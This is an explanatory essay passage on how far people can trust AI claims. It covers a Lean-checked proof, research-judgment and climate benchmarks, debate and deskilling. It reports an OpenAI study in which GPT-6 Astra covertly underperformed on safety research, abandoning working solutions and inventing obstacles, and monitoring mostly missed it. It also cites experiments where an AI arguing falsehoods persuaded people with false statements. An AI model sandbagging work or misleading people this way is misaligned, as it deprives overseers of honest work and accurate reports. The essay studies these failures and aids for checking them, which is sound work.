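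OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so persuasive writing could not help it pass. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Mathematicians would ordinarily be suspicious of a strange new construction from an untested author for a long time, but because a computer had checked this one, they could accept the result before they understood it.

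They still have to trust Lean's core, which could contain a mistake, although the core is small and many people have examined it. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement is the Unique Games Conjecture and not an easier claim that resembles it, but this requires reading some definitions, not judging the whole proof. The AI's track record doesn't matter, because a system that failed 99 times in 100 could still be an excellent source of theorems if it passed on only the proofs that Lean accepted.

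A machine capable of such a proof doesn't necessarily have good judgment about less definite matters. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one such matter by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Someone tossing a coin would score at least 60% about one time in 25. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models, two of which scored near chance, and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Experts can misjudge research too, so a model might occasionally be right where it disagreed with them. But no tool can check a research proposal the way Lean checks a proof, and until the research is done there is little besides the experts' labels to compare the model's choices with.

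Accuracy can drop within a single subject too. In the UNESCO tests, the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook climate questions correctly. When asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, the strongest scored 71% to 77%. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, models averaged 33.8%, no better than guessing. Average accuracy also fell from 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili, so a Swahili speaker who relied on a model's English scores would trust it too much.

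A machine may also do a task less well than it can. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and some as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 16% of the graded items in the capabilities version and about 10% in the safety version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but didn't find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance.

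This is a failure of what Jäger calls being prepared to help. A good record on ordinary coding would not have revealed it, because the model's behavior depended on what it thought the work was for. OpenAI found it by keeping the task the same and changing its stated purpose. Ruth could try a small version of this by asking her question twice, once as a teacher who favors repeating a year and once as a parent who opposes it.

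### Aids for claims that are hard to check

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, proposes that trust in AI as a source of knowledge should depend on demonstrated competence, on whether others can test its claims and disprove false ones, and on intellectually virtuous behavior. The last two seem most important where nobody can measure competence directly. The paper also calls for technical systems that record where information came from.

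Sources are the simplest aid. If the machine cites a study, Ruth can check whether it exists and matches the machine's description. She needs to open it, because even the strongest models in the UNESCO tests often misjudged what a piece of evidence supported. Checking the study won't show her others that the machine left out, so she would do well to ask separately for the best evidence on the other side.

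A second model can help in the same limited way, by catching mistakes that two systems are unlikely to share. It is more useful when it disagrees with the first than when it agrees. If two chatbots give Ruth opposite answers, at least one is wrong, and she can look up the point where their reasons diverge.

In a method called debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that a lie will be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is attacking it. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate can help weaker judges reach the truth. Jones and colleagues note that when the judge instead questioned a single AI, which might be defending either answer, more skillful AIs reduced the truth's advantage.

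Jones's own experiments suggest how hard it is to judge a claim with only one adviser. At low confidence, people were about as easy to talk into a falsehood as out of one. At 90% confidence, the truth had an advantage. The researchers estimated that an AI defending the right answer would persuade 77% of people who were confidently wrong, while one defending the wrong answer would persuade 60% of those who were confidently right. An opponent might keep many of that 60% from being persuaded by pointing out the AI's false statements, which it made in 94% of the conversations where it defended a falsehood.

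*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on people who already held mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and climate change. They judged claims about these topics more accurately after hearing two AIs argue than after consulting one. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views, but skeptics who had started out wrong also moved towards the truth on average. This is encouraging, given that people judged the Supreme Court by its rulings. But these were factual claims with accepted answers. If the question were what a school owes to parents, a debate could show Ruth arguments she hadn't considered, but neither side could win by catching the other in a false statement, and she would again have to rely on her own moral views to pick the winner.

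### Whether relying on machines weakens the ability to check them

All these aids work only for people who can follow an argument, read a study or notice an odd answer. Marchal and colleagues list "cognitive deskilling" among the main risks of badly designed AI, and two studies of particular skills suggest the worry is justified.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centers in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to help them spot precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have got used to the AI's help. But the study wasn't randomized, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second.

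Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who were practicing mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and some had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised students' marks during practice by 48%, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well on the exam as those without AI, despite much larger gains during practice. The harm seems to have come from letting the chatbot supply the answers, which is also how most people use one.

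Neither study tested whether people became worse at catching an AI's mistakes, which is a different skill from finding growths or solving equations. Jones and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own but were no better at resisting the AI. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly better at resisting it, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation, though some other trait might explain the difference. If enjoying hard thinking does help, people who habitually leave the thinking to a machine could become easier to mislead well before they forget anything they know.
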